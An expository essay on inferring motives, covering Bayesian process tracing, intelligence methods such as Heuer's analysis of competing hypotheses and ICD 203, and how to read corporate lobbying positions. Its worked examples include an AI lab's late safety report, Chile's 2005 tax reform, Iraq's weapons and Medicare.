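Suppose the two explanations start out equally probable. Executives who didn't know about the legal risk could hardly have delayed the report because of it, so failing the hoop test lowers the probability of liability avoidance from 0.5 to 0.09. Passing it raises the probability only to 0.66, because executives with other motives might also have known about the risk. Finding the smoking gun raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 0.45, because few executives would put such a motive in writing even if they had it. A doubly decisive test would settle the question either way, but investigators rarely get one.

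Missing evidence can therefore be very informative. In "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story for which Collier wrote a teaching exercise, a dog stays quiet while someone takes a racehorse from its stable. The dog would probably have barked at a stranger, so the main suspect, whom the dog doesn't know, fails a hoop test.

Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the same fact can be a straw in the wind to one researcher and a hoop test to another who knows more about the case. Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories altogether, because they think the names encourage researchers to treat evidence as a pass-or-fail test. They point to a published illustration of a smoking gun that used probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, a ratio of only 4, which would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.8. The names are still useful for planning an investigation. Someone with little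 time can look for a hoop test first, since one failure may be enough to set a suspicion aside.

### The late report in numbers

The journalist begins with no reason to prefer any of her three explanations, so she gives each a probability of 1/3. She then learns that lawyers cut passages about risk from a draft, and that the company's safety reports began running late before anyone sued it. She uses Bayes's rule to combine the evidence. For each explanation, she multiplies the starting probability by the probability of each piece of evidence if that explanation is true. She then divides each result by the sum of all three.

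| | Liability avoidance | Competitive speed | Staff shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The report is late | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lawyers cut passages about risk | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Delays began before any lawsuit | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| Final probability | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The report's lateness made the journalist suspicious, but it doesn't affect the answer because its probability is the same in all three columns. The lawyers' cuts alone would raise the probability of liability avoidance to 0.67. The early delays bring it back down to 0.46, because a company that nobody has sued has less reason to worry about lawsuits. Liability avoidance is now the most probable explanation, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right. She could fairly write that it is the leading suspicion, but not that the company delayed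 the report to avoid being sued.

All these inputs are guesses, so she should see what happens when she changes them one at a time.

| Change | Liability avoidance | Competitive speed | Staff shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| The lawyers often cut such passages anyway (0.6, 0.5 and 0.4) | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| A company avoiding liability would often start before anyone sued (0.6 instead of 0.3) | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
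| Liability avoidance starts at 0.6 and each rival at 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

If the lawyers routinely remove such passages, competitive speed becomes the leading explanation. She may be able to check this by comparing drafts of reports that the company published on time. If the lawyers cut those just as heavily, she can learn little from their cuts to the late report.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Suppose a newspaper also reports that lawyers cut the passages. If the journalist counts the story as a second piece of evidence with the same probabilities, the probability of liability avoidance rises to 0.76. But if the newspaper relied on the same leaked draft, the story adds no new evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.46.

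Pieces of evidence can also be connected in less obvious ways, so strictly, each probability should take account of the evidence already counted. If the company was avoiding liability and its lawyers were cutting passages about risk, it may worry about lawsuits before they arrive. That would raise the probability of early delays from 0.3 to perhaps 0.5, and the final figure for liability avoidance would be 0.59. Fairfield and Charman stress that such connections depend on the hypothesis, so an analyst can't establish that two sources are independent just by checking that they have never met.

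### When more than one motive is at work

The calculation so far assumes that exactly one explanation is true, but a company can fear a lawsuit and race a competitor at the same time. In 2017 the political scientist Sherry Zaks made this point about process tracing in general. Collier had treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive in his article, but in 2019 he added a note saying that the four tests are far more useful when researchers also consider the other relationships between rivals that Zaks identified. If an analyst leaves combinations of motives off the list of explanations, evidence for one motive automatically counts against the others, even when it has no bearing on them.

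To handle mixed motives, Fairfield and Charman state each mixture as a separate hypothesis. Their example is presidents who abandon promises to protect domestic industry, either because they think doing so is best for voters or because they want the private gains that open markets would bring them. The five hypotheses are that the motive was predominantly the voters' interests, mostly the voters' interests, equal parts of each, mostly private gain, or predominantly private gain. They admit that it is hard to draw an exact line between "mostly" and "predominantly".

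A clearer way to divide motives is to ask whether the company would have acted differently without a given reason. The fear of lawsuits and the race with a competitor might each have been enough to delay the report, or the delay might have required both. Suppose the journalist adds the mixture that requires both to her list and gives all four hypotheses a starting probability of 1/4. Under this mixture, she gives the lawyers' cuts a probability of 0.5 and the early delays 0.6. Lateness again has a probability of 0.9 under every hypothesis. Her updated probabilities are 0.43 for the mixture, 0.26 for liability alone, 0.20 for speed alone and 0.10 for staff shortage.

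The probability that liability was the only motive has dropped from 0.46 to 0.26, but the probability that the report would have been on time without the fear of lawsuits has risen to 0.70, the combined probability of the two hypotheses that include liability. Some of that rise comes from how she set up the problem. Two of her four equally probable hypotheses involve liability, so she started with an even chance that it mattered, up from one in three. If she had divided the original third between liability alone and the mixture, the total would have been 0.53. Anyone who reports a probability for a motive should therefore say whether it includes mixtures and what it was before the evidence.

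### Why Chile's right-wing parties voted against their own supporters

Fairfield and Charman also carried out the full calculation for a real case. In 2005 Chile abolished a tax break for owners of certain shares, who belonged to the richest 0.5 per cent of the population. The right-wing opposition had a majority in the Senate and had long defended the tax break, but voted to abolish it during a presidential campaign. Catholic bishops had denounced the country's inequality, and the right's candidate, Joaquín Lavín, had blamed it on the centre-left government. President Ricardo Lagos replied by challenging the opposition to stop talking and help him abolish the tax break within 24 hours.

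Fairfield, who had interviewed many of the people involved, thought the challenge had made the right afraid of losing votes. She and Charman compared this with three other explanations. Chile's stable institutions might have encouraged the parties to compromise. The right's wealthy supporters might have had less to lose, because a 1998 reform had closed the tax break to newcomers. Or the right might have followed the material interests of the median voter, the one in the middle of the political range, as parties do in some economic models.

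The table gives the likelihood ratios in favour of Lagos's challenge that their probabilities imply.

| Evidence | Against compromise | Against weaker interest of the rich | Against the median voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right had blocked abolition several times since 1990 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Lagos and a finance official said that the challenge had forced the right's hand | 10 | 10 | 10 |
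| Talks with business about abolition had failed after 2001 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| A technical adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A conservative newspaper reported that Lavín's advisers saw the bill as a trap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A right-wing deputy said his side gave way to protect its candidate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 833 |

The testimony of Lagos and his official is the weakest evidence against the rivals, taken together. They had a reason to tell this story even if it was false, because it made the government look clever. The right-wing deputy had no such reason, since he was admitting that his party had done something popular against its will. Fairfield and Charman thought there was only a 5 per cent chance he would say this even if it was true, but a far smaller chance if it was not. Another deputy told Fairfield that the right had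 backed the bill because Lavín agreed with it. They put the probability of that remark at around 50 per cent under every explanation, so it did not help them choose between the explanations.

In each case they treated as evidence the fact that a person had said something, not that it was true. To avoid counting one story several times, they combined the statements by Lagos and his official, because the two had presumably discussed the matter, and treated three articles in the same newspaper as one piece of evidence.

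If all the explanations start with equal probabilities, Fairfield's ends up almost certain, and its closest rival, the median voter explanation, ends up with a probability of about three in a trillion. A sceptic who gave Fairfield's explanation a starting probability of only three in a million would be 97 per cent sure it was right after the first four pieces of evidence.

These figures are far more precise than the judgements behind them. Fairfield and Charman found it too hard to estimate tiny probabilities directly, so they estimated how probable each piece of evidence was under the explanation that fitted it best and then chose a ratio. They chose the ratios on a logarithmic scale, like the decibel scale for sound, and set strong evidence at 30 decibels, roughly the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. Thirty decibels is a ratio of 1,000, so that number fills half of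 the table.

If the explanations start out equally likely, the conclusion survives much lower ratios. Capping every number in the table at 3 would still leave Fairfield's explanation with a probability of 99 per cent, because none of the six pieces of evidence favours a rival. But the imaginary sceptic would remain unconvinced, so the claim that the evidence would persuade almost anyone does depend on the large ratios. Fairfield and Charman ran a milder check, dividing most of the large ratios by 50. A reader would then have to start with odds of about 10,000 to 1 against Fairfield's explanation to finish undecided between it and the median-voter explanation.

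They also checked whether the order in which they considered the evidence affected the result, which it should not. When they went through the six pieces in a different order, some of their combined probabilities changed by several orders of magnitude, and they had to adjust the numbers in both versions until the two agreed. In the new order, the imaginary sceptic was 99 per cent sure of the median-voter explanation after two pieces of evidence, but the third refuted it, so an investigator who had stopped after two would have been confident in the wrong explanation.

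They also assumed that only one explanation could be true, although they mentioned possible mixtures. Perhaps Lagos's challenge worked only because the tax break was worth less to the rich by 2005. That mixture would predict all six pieces of evidence about as well as the challenge alone does. The evidence gives good reason to think that the right would not have given way without the challenge, but we can't tell from it whether the same challenge would have succeeded in 1995.

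### The dispute over numerical probabilities

Supporters claim that the method lets researchers draw causal conclusions while moving back and forth between theory and evidence, that the order of the evidence doesn't matter, that it makes researchers engage fully with rival explanations, and that it protects them from confirmation bias and from inventing hypotheses to fit the facts. Zaks (2020), who became the method's most prominent critic, examined these four claims in *Updating Bayesian(s)*. She accepted that the method offers a useful framework for the first, but concluded that, as it stood, it introduced more bias than it removed. She also asked what else researchers could have learned in the time it takes to master.

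Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that she had misunderstood several of the basics, including what it means for hypotheses to be mutually exclusive and how to compare more than two. One disagreement was over whether the work becomes unmanageable as the number of hypotheses grows. Ten hypotheses make 45 pairs, but they pointed out that an analyst who has compared one hypothesis with each of the other nine can get the remaining ratios by division. That is correct, but the analyst must still do the harder work of judging how probable each piece of evidence is under each of the ten hypotheses.

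Zaks (2022), in *Return to the Scene of the Crime*, answered by trying the method on about the simplest case she could find, her critics' example of a murder with two suspects. Either Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to the scene and Adam did the killing. A witness saw Adam's car nearby, and receipts put Bertrand at a restaurant out of town. Bertrand had also left a voicemail asking the victim to drop off some documents near the scene. Zaks found the two men working together 12 times as probable as Adam alone and about 1,100 times as probable as Bertrand alone.

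She didn't trust the result, because nearly every number depended on something she didn't know. Adam might often drive through that neighbourhood. Bertrand might have lent a friend his credit card to create an alibi, and the victim might have run errands for him every week. She asked how the method would work in real political research if a murder with a closed list of suspects raised so many questions.

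Fairfield and Charman had already conceded much of this in the abstract of their 2017 article, which warns that when researchers put numbers on qualitative evidence, the probabilities always "cannot be unambiguously specified". They still think the numbers are useful for showing exactly where two scholars disagree. Their trouble with the order of the Chilean evidence supports Zaks on another point. The order may not matter in theory, but it affected the probabilities that these two experts in the method first wrote down.

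An analyst can also apply the same reasoning in words, by saying that a piece of evidence is much more likely under one explanation than another. Zaks once thought this more promising than the arithmetic, but she changed her mind after trying it. She couldn't see how to combine several verbal judgements, or how a reader would check the result. With numbers, researchers at least have to show what they assumed.

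Changing the probabilities in her murder case shows which facts are most worth checking. She gave Bertrand's receipts a probability of 0.005 if he was the sole killer. If he might well have lent out his card, and the figure should be 0.1, the probability that the two men worked together falls only from 92 to 91 per cent. Suppose instead that the victim often ran errands for Bertrand, so that the voicemail had a probability of 0.3 rather than 0.05 if Adam acted alone. The probability that the men worked together then falls to 67 per cent. A detective with time to check only one of these possibilities should therefore ask about the errands.

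## Methods from intelligence analysis for judging intentions

Intelligence analysts have much the same job as Zaks's detective, except that their suspects are usually foreign governments that can hide what they are doing. They distinguish an adversary's *capability* (what it could do) from its *intention* (what it plans to do). Intention is harder to judge, because tanks take years to build and can be photographed by satellites, while a plan may exist only in a few people's heads and can change overnight. Even analysts who know a government's intention may not know its motive, since it might plan the same invasion out of greed or fear.

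### Reading intentions from capabilities

Analysts often infer intentions from capabilities, which are easier to see. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo documented this in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. She studied British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

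In the 1930s Britain's Chiefs of Staff seldom discussed what Germany wanted. When they did, they inferred it from the pace of German rearmament, assuming that Hitler would not risk war before his forces were ready. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin used the same method but was more accurate. In November 1938 he predicted that Germany would probably go to war the following autumn, because he thought its army would then be at its peak.

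American estimates of Soviet intentions were sometimes circular. Analysts forecast the future Soviet arsenal from assumptions about Moscow's intentions, and then used the forecast to infer those intentions. Yarhi-Milo found that they did not always notice they were doing this.

Political leaders relied instead on their own theories about the adversary and on impressions from face-to-face meetings, including tone of voice and mood. Neville Chamberlain gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, and Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev did much to convince him that Soviet aims had changed. Others hardly changed their minds. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still thought the Soviet Union was expansionist despite Gorbachev's concessions, and Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought it merely opportunistic even after it invaded Afghanistan. Yarhi-Milo did not try to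 establish who was right, but Chamberlain's mistake is a warning against trusting personal impressions.

People who study AI companies can read too much into a company's resources or into their personal impressions of its leaders. A large lobbying budget shows that a company could fight a bill, but not which bills it wants to fight or why. A journalist who has interviewed the chief executive may give too much weight to how sincere the executive seemed.

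### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded five months later. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The analysts had good reasons to be suspicious. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a nuclear programme far more advanced than Western agencies had thought. Saddam Hussein then obstructed inspectors for years, even though this kept Iraq under crippling sanctions. Analysts struggled to see why he would do that if he had nothing to hide, so they inferred from his apparent motive that he had weapons.

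Analysts then used the same motive to explain why nobody could find the weapons. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons, and had treated contrary information as a sign of Iraqi deception. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence found that analysts tended to overreact to past errors. British analysts had once underestimated Iraq, so they were inclined to assume the worst.

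Failing to find weapons can't be evidence that they exist. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons. If it does, the analyst thinks an inspection of a suspected site has a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing. If it doesn't, the chance is 100 per cent. One clean inspection should barely change the analyst's estimate, but after thirty the likelihood ratio is 0.95 to the power of thirty, or about 0.21, and the analyst should be only 66 per cent sure. This calculation assumes that the inspections are independent. If Iraq kept everything in one place that no inspector knew about, thirty clean inspections elsewhere would be little more informative than one, but they still wouldn't make it more likely that Iraq had weapons.

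In 2002 American intelligence intercepted a conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Analysts took this as concealment. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray later studied captured Iraqi documents for the US military. In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), they argued that the regime was by then trying to comply with UN resolutions, and was removing traces of old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing incriminating. The order would be expected under either explanation, so the message gave little reason to prefer one to the other.

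Saddam also had motives that the analysts did not take seriously enough. Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group when it published its findings, concluded that Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted but also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. Jervis, who reviewed the failure for the CIA and wrote about it in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), thinks the analysts' inference was plausible. He thinks better analysis would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq was disarmed, but would have made them much less certain that it was armed.

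A researcher would repeat the Iraq analysts' mistake if she found no incriminating emails at an AI company and grew more suspicious because she assumed its lawyers had taught everyone what not to write.

### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

In 2004 Congress required American intelligence agencies to make more use of methods that force analysts to consider alternatives. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It has eight steps:

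1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see things differently.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that should have turned up but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
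4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not help to choose between them.
5. Rank the hypotheses by the evidence against them. The one with the least against it is the most likely.
6. Check how far the ranking depends on a few items that could be wrong, misleading or open to another reading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

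The third step is to work across the rows, which shows how much of the evidence for one theory also fits the others. People with a favourite theory tend to work down its column instead, collecting everything that fits. Heuer compares evidence that fits several theories to a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

Heuer also warns about inferring motives from interests. In the closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, he says that an analyst's assumptions about what is in another country's national interest may influence the conclusion more than the evidence does. He advises analysts to state those assumptions and ask whether different ones would change the result.

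The fifth step is the weak one. It resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. That idea applies to universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. But a single fact seldom completely rules out a claim about why a company took a particular action, and some facts can strongly support such a claim.

Suppose an AI lab stops publishing what data it trains its models on. It may fear copyright lawsuits or want to keep useful information from competitors. An analyst scores a piece of evidence −1 against a hypothesis if the evidence had less than an even chance of occurring were the hypothesis true, −2 if that chance was below one in ten, and 0 otherwise. The probabilities are invented.

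| Evidence | Probability if it fears lawsuits | Probability if it fears competitors | Score for lawsuits | Score for competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had yet sued the lab over its data | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| The lab told reporters it was protecting trade secrets | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| Two competitors stopped publishing at about the same time | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| The lab still publishes the data for models trained only on licensed material | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0 | −2 |
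| Total | | | −3 | −2 |

Heuer's rule implies that the lab was probably worried about competitors. But if the two hypotheses start out equally likely and the items are independent, Bayes's rule gives a probability of 0.86 that the lab feared lawsuits. The last item is twenty times as likely under the lawsuit hypothesis, which outweighs the three items that each favour the competitor hypothesis by only 1.5 to 1.

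The analyst could have avoided the mistake by removing the first three items at step four as too weak to help. But the result would then depend on which items she considered weak, and the method gives little guidance on that. Scoring also undervalues a smoking gun. The executive's note in the earlier table of tests had a likelihood ratio of 20, but on this scale it would score −1 against liability avoidance and −2 against the rival. One more weak item favouring the rival could cancel that one-point difference.

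### Experiments on whether the method works

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had on average 14 months' experience. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes in an imaginary region a captured man belonged to. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day's training in ACH and used it on the task. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common twelve characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language or using social media. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent.

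Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH (36 per cent) chose the Conda, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33 per cent). Only three of the ACH group took account of the tribes' sizes, which the method does not mention, while 13 of the others did. The ACH group were also less consistent, and nine of them reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own matrix.

Only five of the trained analysts followed the fifth step, ranking the tribes solely by the evidence against them. Another 19 counted evidence on both sides, which makes better use of the information. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a short course, rather than as Heuer designed it.

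In a questionnaire after the task, the same 50 analysts estimated the probability of each of the four tribes. The four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but the total averaged 177 per cent in the ACH group and 154 per cent in the other. The ACH group's estimates were also slightly further from the right answers, though both differences could easily be due to chance. But analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which characteristics were informative. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the others. Within the ACH group, however, those who judged this well were hardly any more accurate about the tribes.

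Adjusting each analyst's estimates to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging all 50 analysts reduced the error by 61 per cent, which was a bigger improvement than training produced. Some of that gain came from averaging alone, which reduced the error of random guesses by a similar amount. But the analysts' averages also ranked the tribes better as the group grew, unlike the averages of random guesses.

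Other tests have been no more encouraging. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among novices but not among people with analytic experience, who already showed less of it. Another experiment tested the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office teaches, using a scenario adapted from the Iraq intelligence. The method had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first or last. But the experiment had only about a 45 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave a larger sample of 227 people evidence of varying reliability. The judgements of those using ACH were no more coherent than those of people using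 no particular technique.

The tribe puzzle supplied all the hypotheses in advance, so it could not test whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. That help may be ACH's main use in research on motives. A sensible compromise is to keep Heuer's matrix and his habit of working across the rows, but fill the cells with rough probabilities and multiply them.

### Probability and confidence

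The 2002 estimate on Iraq expressed high confidence in judgements based on little evidence. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball. American intelligence officers had not been able to question him directly, and he later admitted that he had made the story up.

American analysts now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, which separates how likely something is from how good the grounds are for thinking so. Likelihood has a fixed vocabulary:

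| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and on the reasoning that connects it to the judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and got about five hundred heads can say with high confidence that the next toss has an even chance of landing heads. If she had heard only that the coin might be bent, but not which way, she might give the same odds with low confidence, because a few tosses could change her mind.

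The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers confuse the two. A judgement about the late safety report in the previous section could therefore read:

> It is likely that the lab would have published its safety report on time if it had not feared lawsuits.

The next sentence would give the confidence: "We have low confidence in this judgement, because it depends on one leaked draft and we do not know how heavily the lawyers edit other reports." "Likely" is based on the journalist's probability of 0.70 when she allowed for mixed motives. With her original three explanations, the probability was 0.46, which would be a "roughly even chance". Low confidence is right because the wording depends on how she set up the problem.

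The model sentence is also clearer than "the lab was motivated by liability", which leaves open whether lawsuits were the only reason.

### Whether intentions can be known at all

Some political scientists think that even careful outsiders can't judge intentions reliably. Sebastian Rosato argues in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015) that great powers can never be confident that others are peaceful. Only a handful of people know a government's plans for war, and they can lie about them. Indirect clues are poor evidence because a state that wants only security may still attack a rival to get it, most great powers need weapons for both attack and defence, and powerful states can break the rules of the institutions they join. Even a correct judgement may soon be out of date, because leaders and their plans change.

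Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Correspondence*, disputed Rosato's argument. Kydd had already built a mathematical model in which two states that distrust each other meet twice, first over a minor issue and then over an important one. The first issue must be valuable enough that a hostile state would rather grab it than pretend to be friendly, but not so valuable that a peaceful state is afraid to cooperate. Kydd proved that such a range always exists, however little the states trust each other. A state that cooperates over an issue in that range sends a costly signal of peaceful intentions that the other can believe.

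In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in a laboratory experiment. Peaceful players recognised each other best when the first stakes were in the middle range, as the model predicts, but the effect was far smaller than predicted. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain, and those who started with little trust cooperated less. These results count against Rosato's strongest claim, since the signals did carry information, but they also suggest that people learn less from such signals than the theory predicts.

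*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) adds that observers often can't tell which issue an action was about. A state may withdraw troops because it has no hostile aims towards its neighbour, or because it needs the troops elsewhere. Similarly, an AI lab may accept outside audits because it cares about safety, or because the audits are little burden to it.

In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Rosato also rejects the idea that many weak clues can add up to a reliable judgement. Ten clues that each favour a hypothesis by 1.5 to 1 would together favour it by about 58 to 1 if they were independent, but they may not be. A government that wants to look peaceful can make its speeches, treaties and troop movements all point the same way, and then ten clues may be worth little more than one.

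The same disagreement continues over China. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, debate whether official statements show that China's intentions have stayed the same. One objection is that China has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals haven't changed. An observer who correctly identified its goals could still be wrong about what it would do next.

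Rosato sets a demanding standard because a government that wrongly trusts a rival may lose a war. A researcher writing about a company's motives can usefully report a motive she thinks is 70 per cent likely, provided she states that probability.

### How companies differ from states

Several of Rosato's obstacles are lower for companies. A government planning a war faces little pressure to reveal it, but the law makes companies disclose much of what they do. In the United States, companies that employ lobbyists must file quarterly reports on how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, though not on whether they supported or opposed each bill. Companies with publicly traded shares must also tell investors about serious risks to the business. If a company's filing mentions the risk of lawsuits over AI, its executives knew about that risk, so the theory that they acted to avoid liability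 passes a hoop test. But most companies in the same business would list the same risk.

Employees also leave, often for competitors, and some talk about what they saw. They may have grievances or own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation. Contracts can also keep them quiet. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their vested equity under the company's exit agreements if they criticised it.

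Through a lawsuit, outsiders can get a court to order a company to hand over internal documents and make its executives answer questions under oath. Intelligence services can rarely do this with a foreign government. But American courts generally let a company withhold confidential legal advice from its lawyers. An executive who delayed a report for fear of being sued would probably have discussed it with a lawyer, while one who delayed it to beat a competitor would have had less reason to. Court records are therefore likely to contain a smaller share of the evidence for liability avoidance than of the evidence for other motives. A researcher who finds no sign of liability avoidance in them should lower her estimate of its likelihood by less than she would if she could read everything.

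## What public positions reveal about what a company wants

Few companies have to hand over their files, but most of those that lobby will testify, sign letters or issue statements about particular bills. These statements are easy to find, but readers can infer too much from them. A company that says it supports a bill may want it to become law, or may expect some law to pass and consider this one the least bad option.

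### How a company can win a vote it has already lost

The political science paper *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) uses a line of six policies to explain the difficulty. Actor A prefers the policies on the left, starting with A0, and Actor B prefers those on the right, starting with B0. The letters below are from the paper, and the second row adds an AI example.

| A0 | A1 | A2 | B2 | B1 | B0 |
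|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Voluntary pledges | Published safety plans | Outside audits | Audits, and a power to block models | A licence for every model |

Suppose a developer would like no rule at all, and a campaign group wants licensing. By the time Congress votes, only licensing and outside audits are under discussion. The developer lobbies for audits, and Congress passes an audit requirement.

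The developer wanted no rule, and its support for audits was strategic. It would have preferred any of the three policies on the left (A0, A1 and A2), while the campaigners got a law they prefer to all three. The decisive contest came before the vote, when those three policies dropped off the agenda. Someone who studied only the vote would wrongly conclude that the developer wanted audits and had more influence than the campaigners. Hacker and Pierson attribute this confusion to *anticipated reactions*, meaning that people in politics guess what others will accept and ask for the best they think they can get.

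Observers can also underestimate how much regulation an organisation wants. One that wants licensing may back published safety plans because nothing stronger can pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A developer's support for a modest bill is therefore consistent with wanting either weaker or stronger rules.

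Hacker and Pierson add that when a law matches what a company says it wants, this doesn't show that the company influenced the law. A firm that praises a law that has been in force for ten years may have given up on repeal, persuaded officials to soften the law's details, or sincerely changed its mind. If the law drove some firms out of business and helped others grow, the industry as a whole will look more favourable to it even if no firm changed its view.

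### Did American employers want Social Security?

Hacker and Pierson were debating the origins of the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave the United States federal old-age pensions and a system of unemployment insurance. The usual view was that such laws pass when workers gain political strength and employers lose it. Peter Swenson argued in *Capitalists Against Markets* (2002) that large employers had good reason to want such laws. Firms that already paid for pensions and other benefits were competing with smaller firms that didn't, and a compulsory national scheme would impose the cost on all firms. He thought this interest became strong enough to explain the Act once the Depression had transformed the labour market.

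Hacker and Pierson replied that employers had lost control of the agenda. Before the Depression, states set social policy, and their politicians feared that raising costs would drive businesses to invest elsewhere, so employers hardly had to lobby. By 1929 only six states had pension laws, and about 1,000 people nationwide received pensions under them. The Depression moved the decision to Washington, where the threat to leave for another state was useless. On this account, employers who spoke up for parts of the Act were choosing the least bad option they had left.

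They accept, however, that employers sometimes genuinely support social programmes. Their example is workers' compensation, which pays injured employees automatically so that they don't need to sue. When the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) sent questionnaires to 25,000 employers in 1910, 95 per cent favoured the idea, because injury lawsuits were expensive and unpredictable. Business groups had supported reform before the states began passing these laws, so they could hardly have been giving in to something inevitable.

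Swenson was unconvinced, noting that some employers had also expressed support for the welfare state in private letters and meetings, where they had less reason to pretend. The two sides could still disagree about whether employers were sincere, even when they agreed on what employers had said.

### Broockman's test

Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, proposed a way to tell whether a group is adjusting its public position to what it can get. If it is, the position should change when the group's prospects change, so a researcher should compare what the group said at different times and to different audiences. He tried this on Medicare, the government health insurance for older Americans that Congress passed in 1965.

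On the surface, organised business seemed to have come round to wanting Medicare. Many business-friendly Republicans voted for it. In February 1965, a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers told John Byrnes, a senior House Republican, in a letter that industry could strongly support the idea that became Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' bills. The Council of State Chambers of Commerce told the Senate that old people who couldn't reasonably pay for medical care should have it provided.

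The dates make this doubtful. In November 1964 Lyndon Johnson won the presidency by a landslide and Democrats gained large majorities in Congress, after which almost everyone expected some version of Medicare to pass. Broockman studied business groups' own papers, recordings of Johnson's telephone calls and minutes of closed committee meetings. He found that the main groups had opposed the programme while they thought they could stop it, and began promoting limited alternatives once they thought they couldn't. Byrnes later said it was obvious that "the truck was on the road", so there was no point in proposing anything that couldn't replace the administration's plan. The White House's guest list for the signing ceremony included union officials and groups for the elderly but nobody from business.

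Broockman gives other reasons why a group might overstate its support. Many drug companies backed the Affordable Care Act of 2010 in return for concessions, although they seem to have preferred no Act to one with those concessions. Groups also give support to gain access to politicians, which is presumably why corporate donors contribute much more to whichever party controls Congress.

Timing matters, as some invented figures show. Suppose we initially think a company is equally likely to want a bill or to be only settling for it.

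| | Probability if it wants the bill | Probability if it is settling |
|---|---|---|
| It endorses the bill while the bill looks hopeless | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| It endorses the bill once passage looks certain | 0.9 | 0.7 |

If a company endorses a bill when passage looks certain, the probability that it wants the bill rises from 0.5 to only 0.56, compared with 0.92 if it endorses the bill when passage looks hopeless. If the company said nothing while the bill was hopeless and endorsed it once passage was certain, the probability falls to 0.35. An analyst who noticed only the late endorsement would therefore raise the estimate when it should fall.

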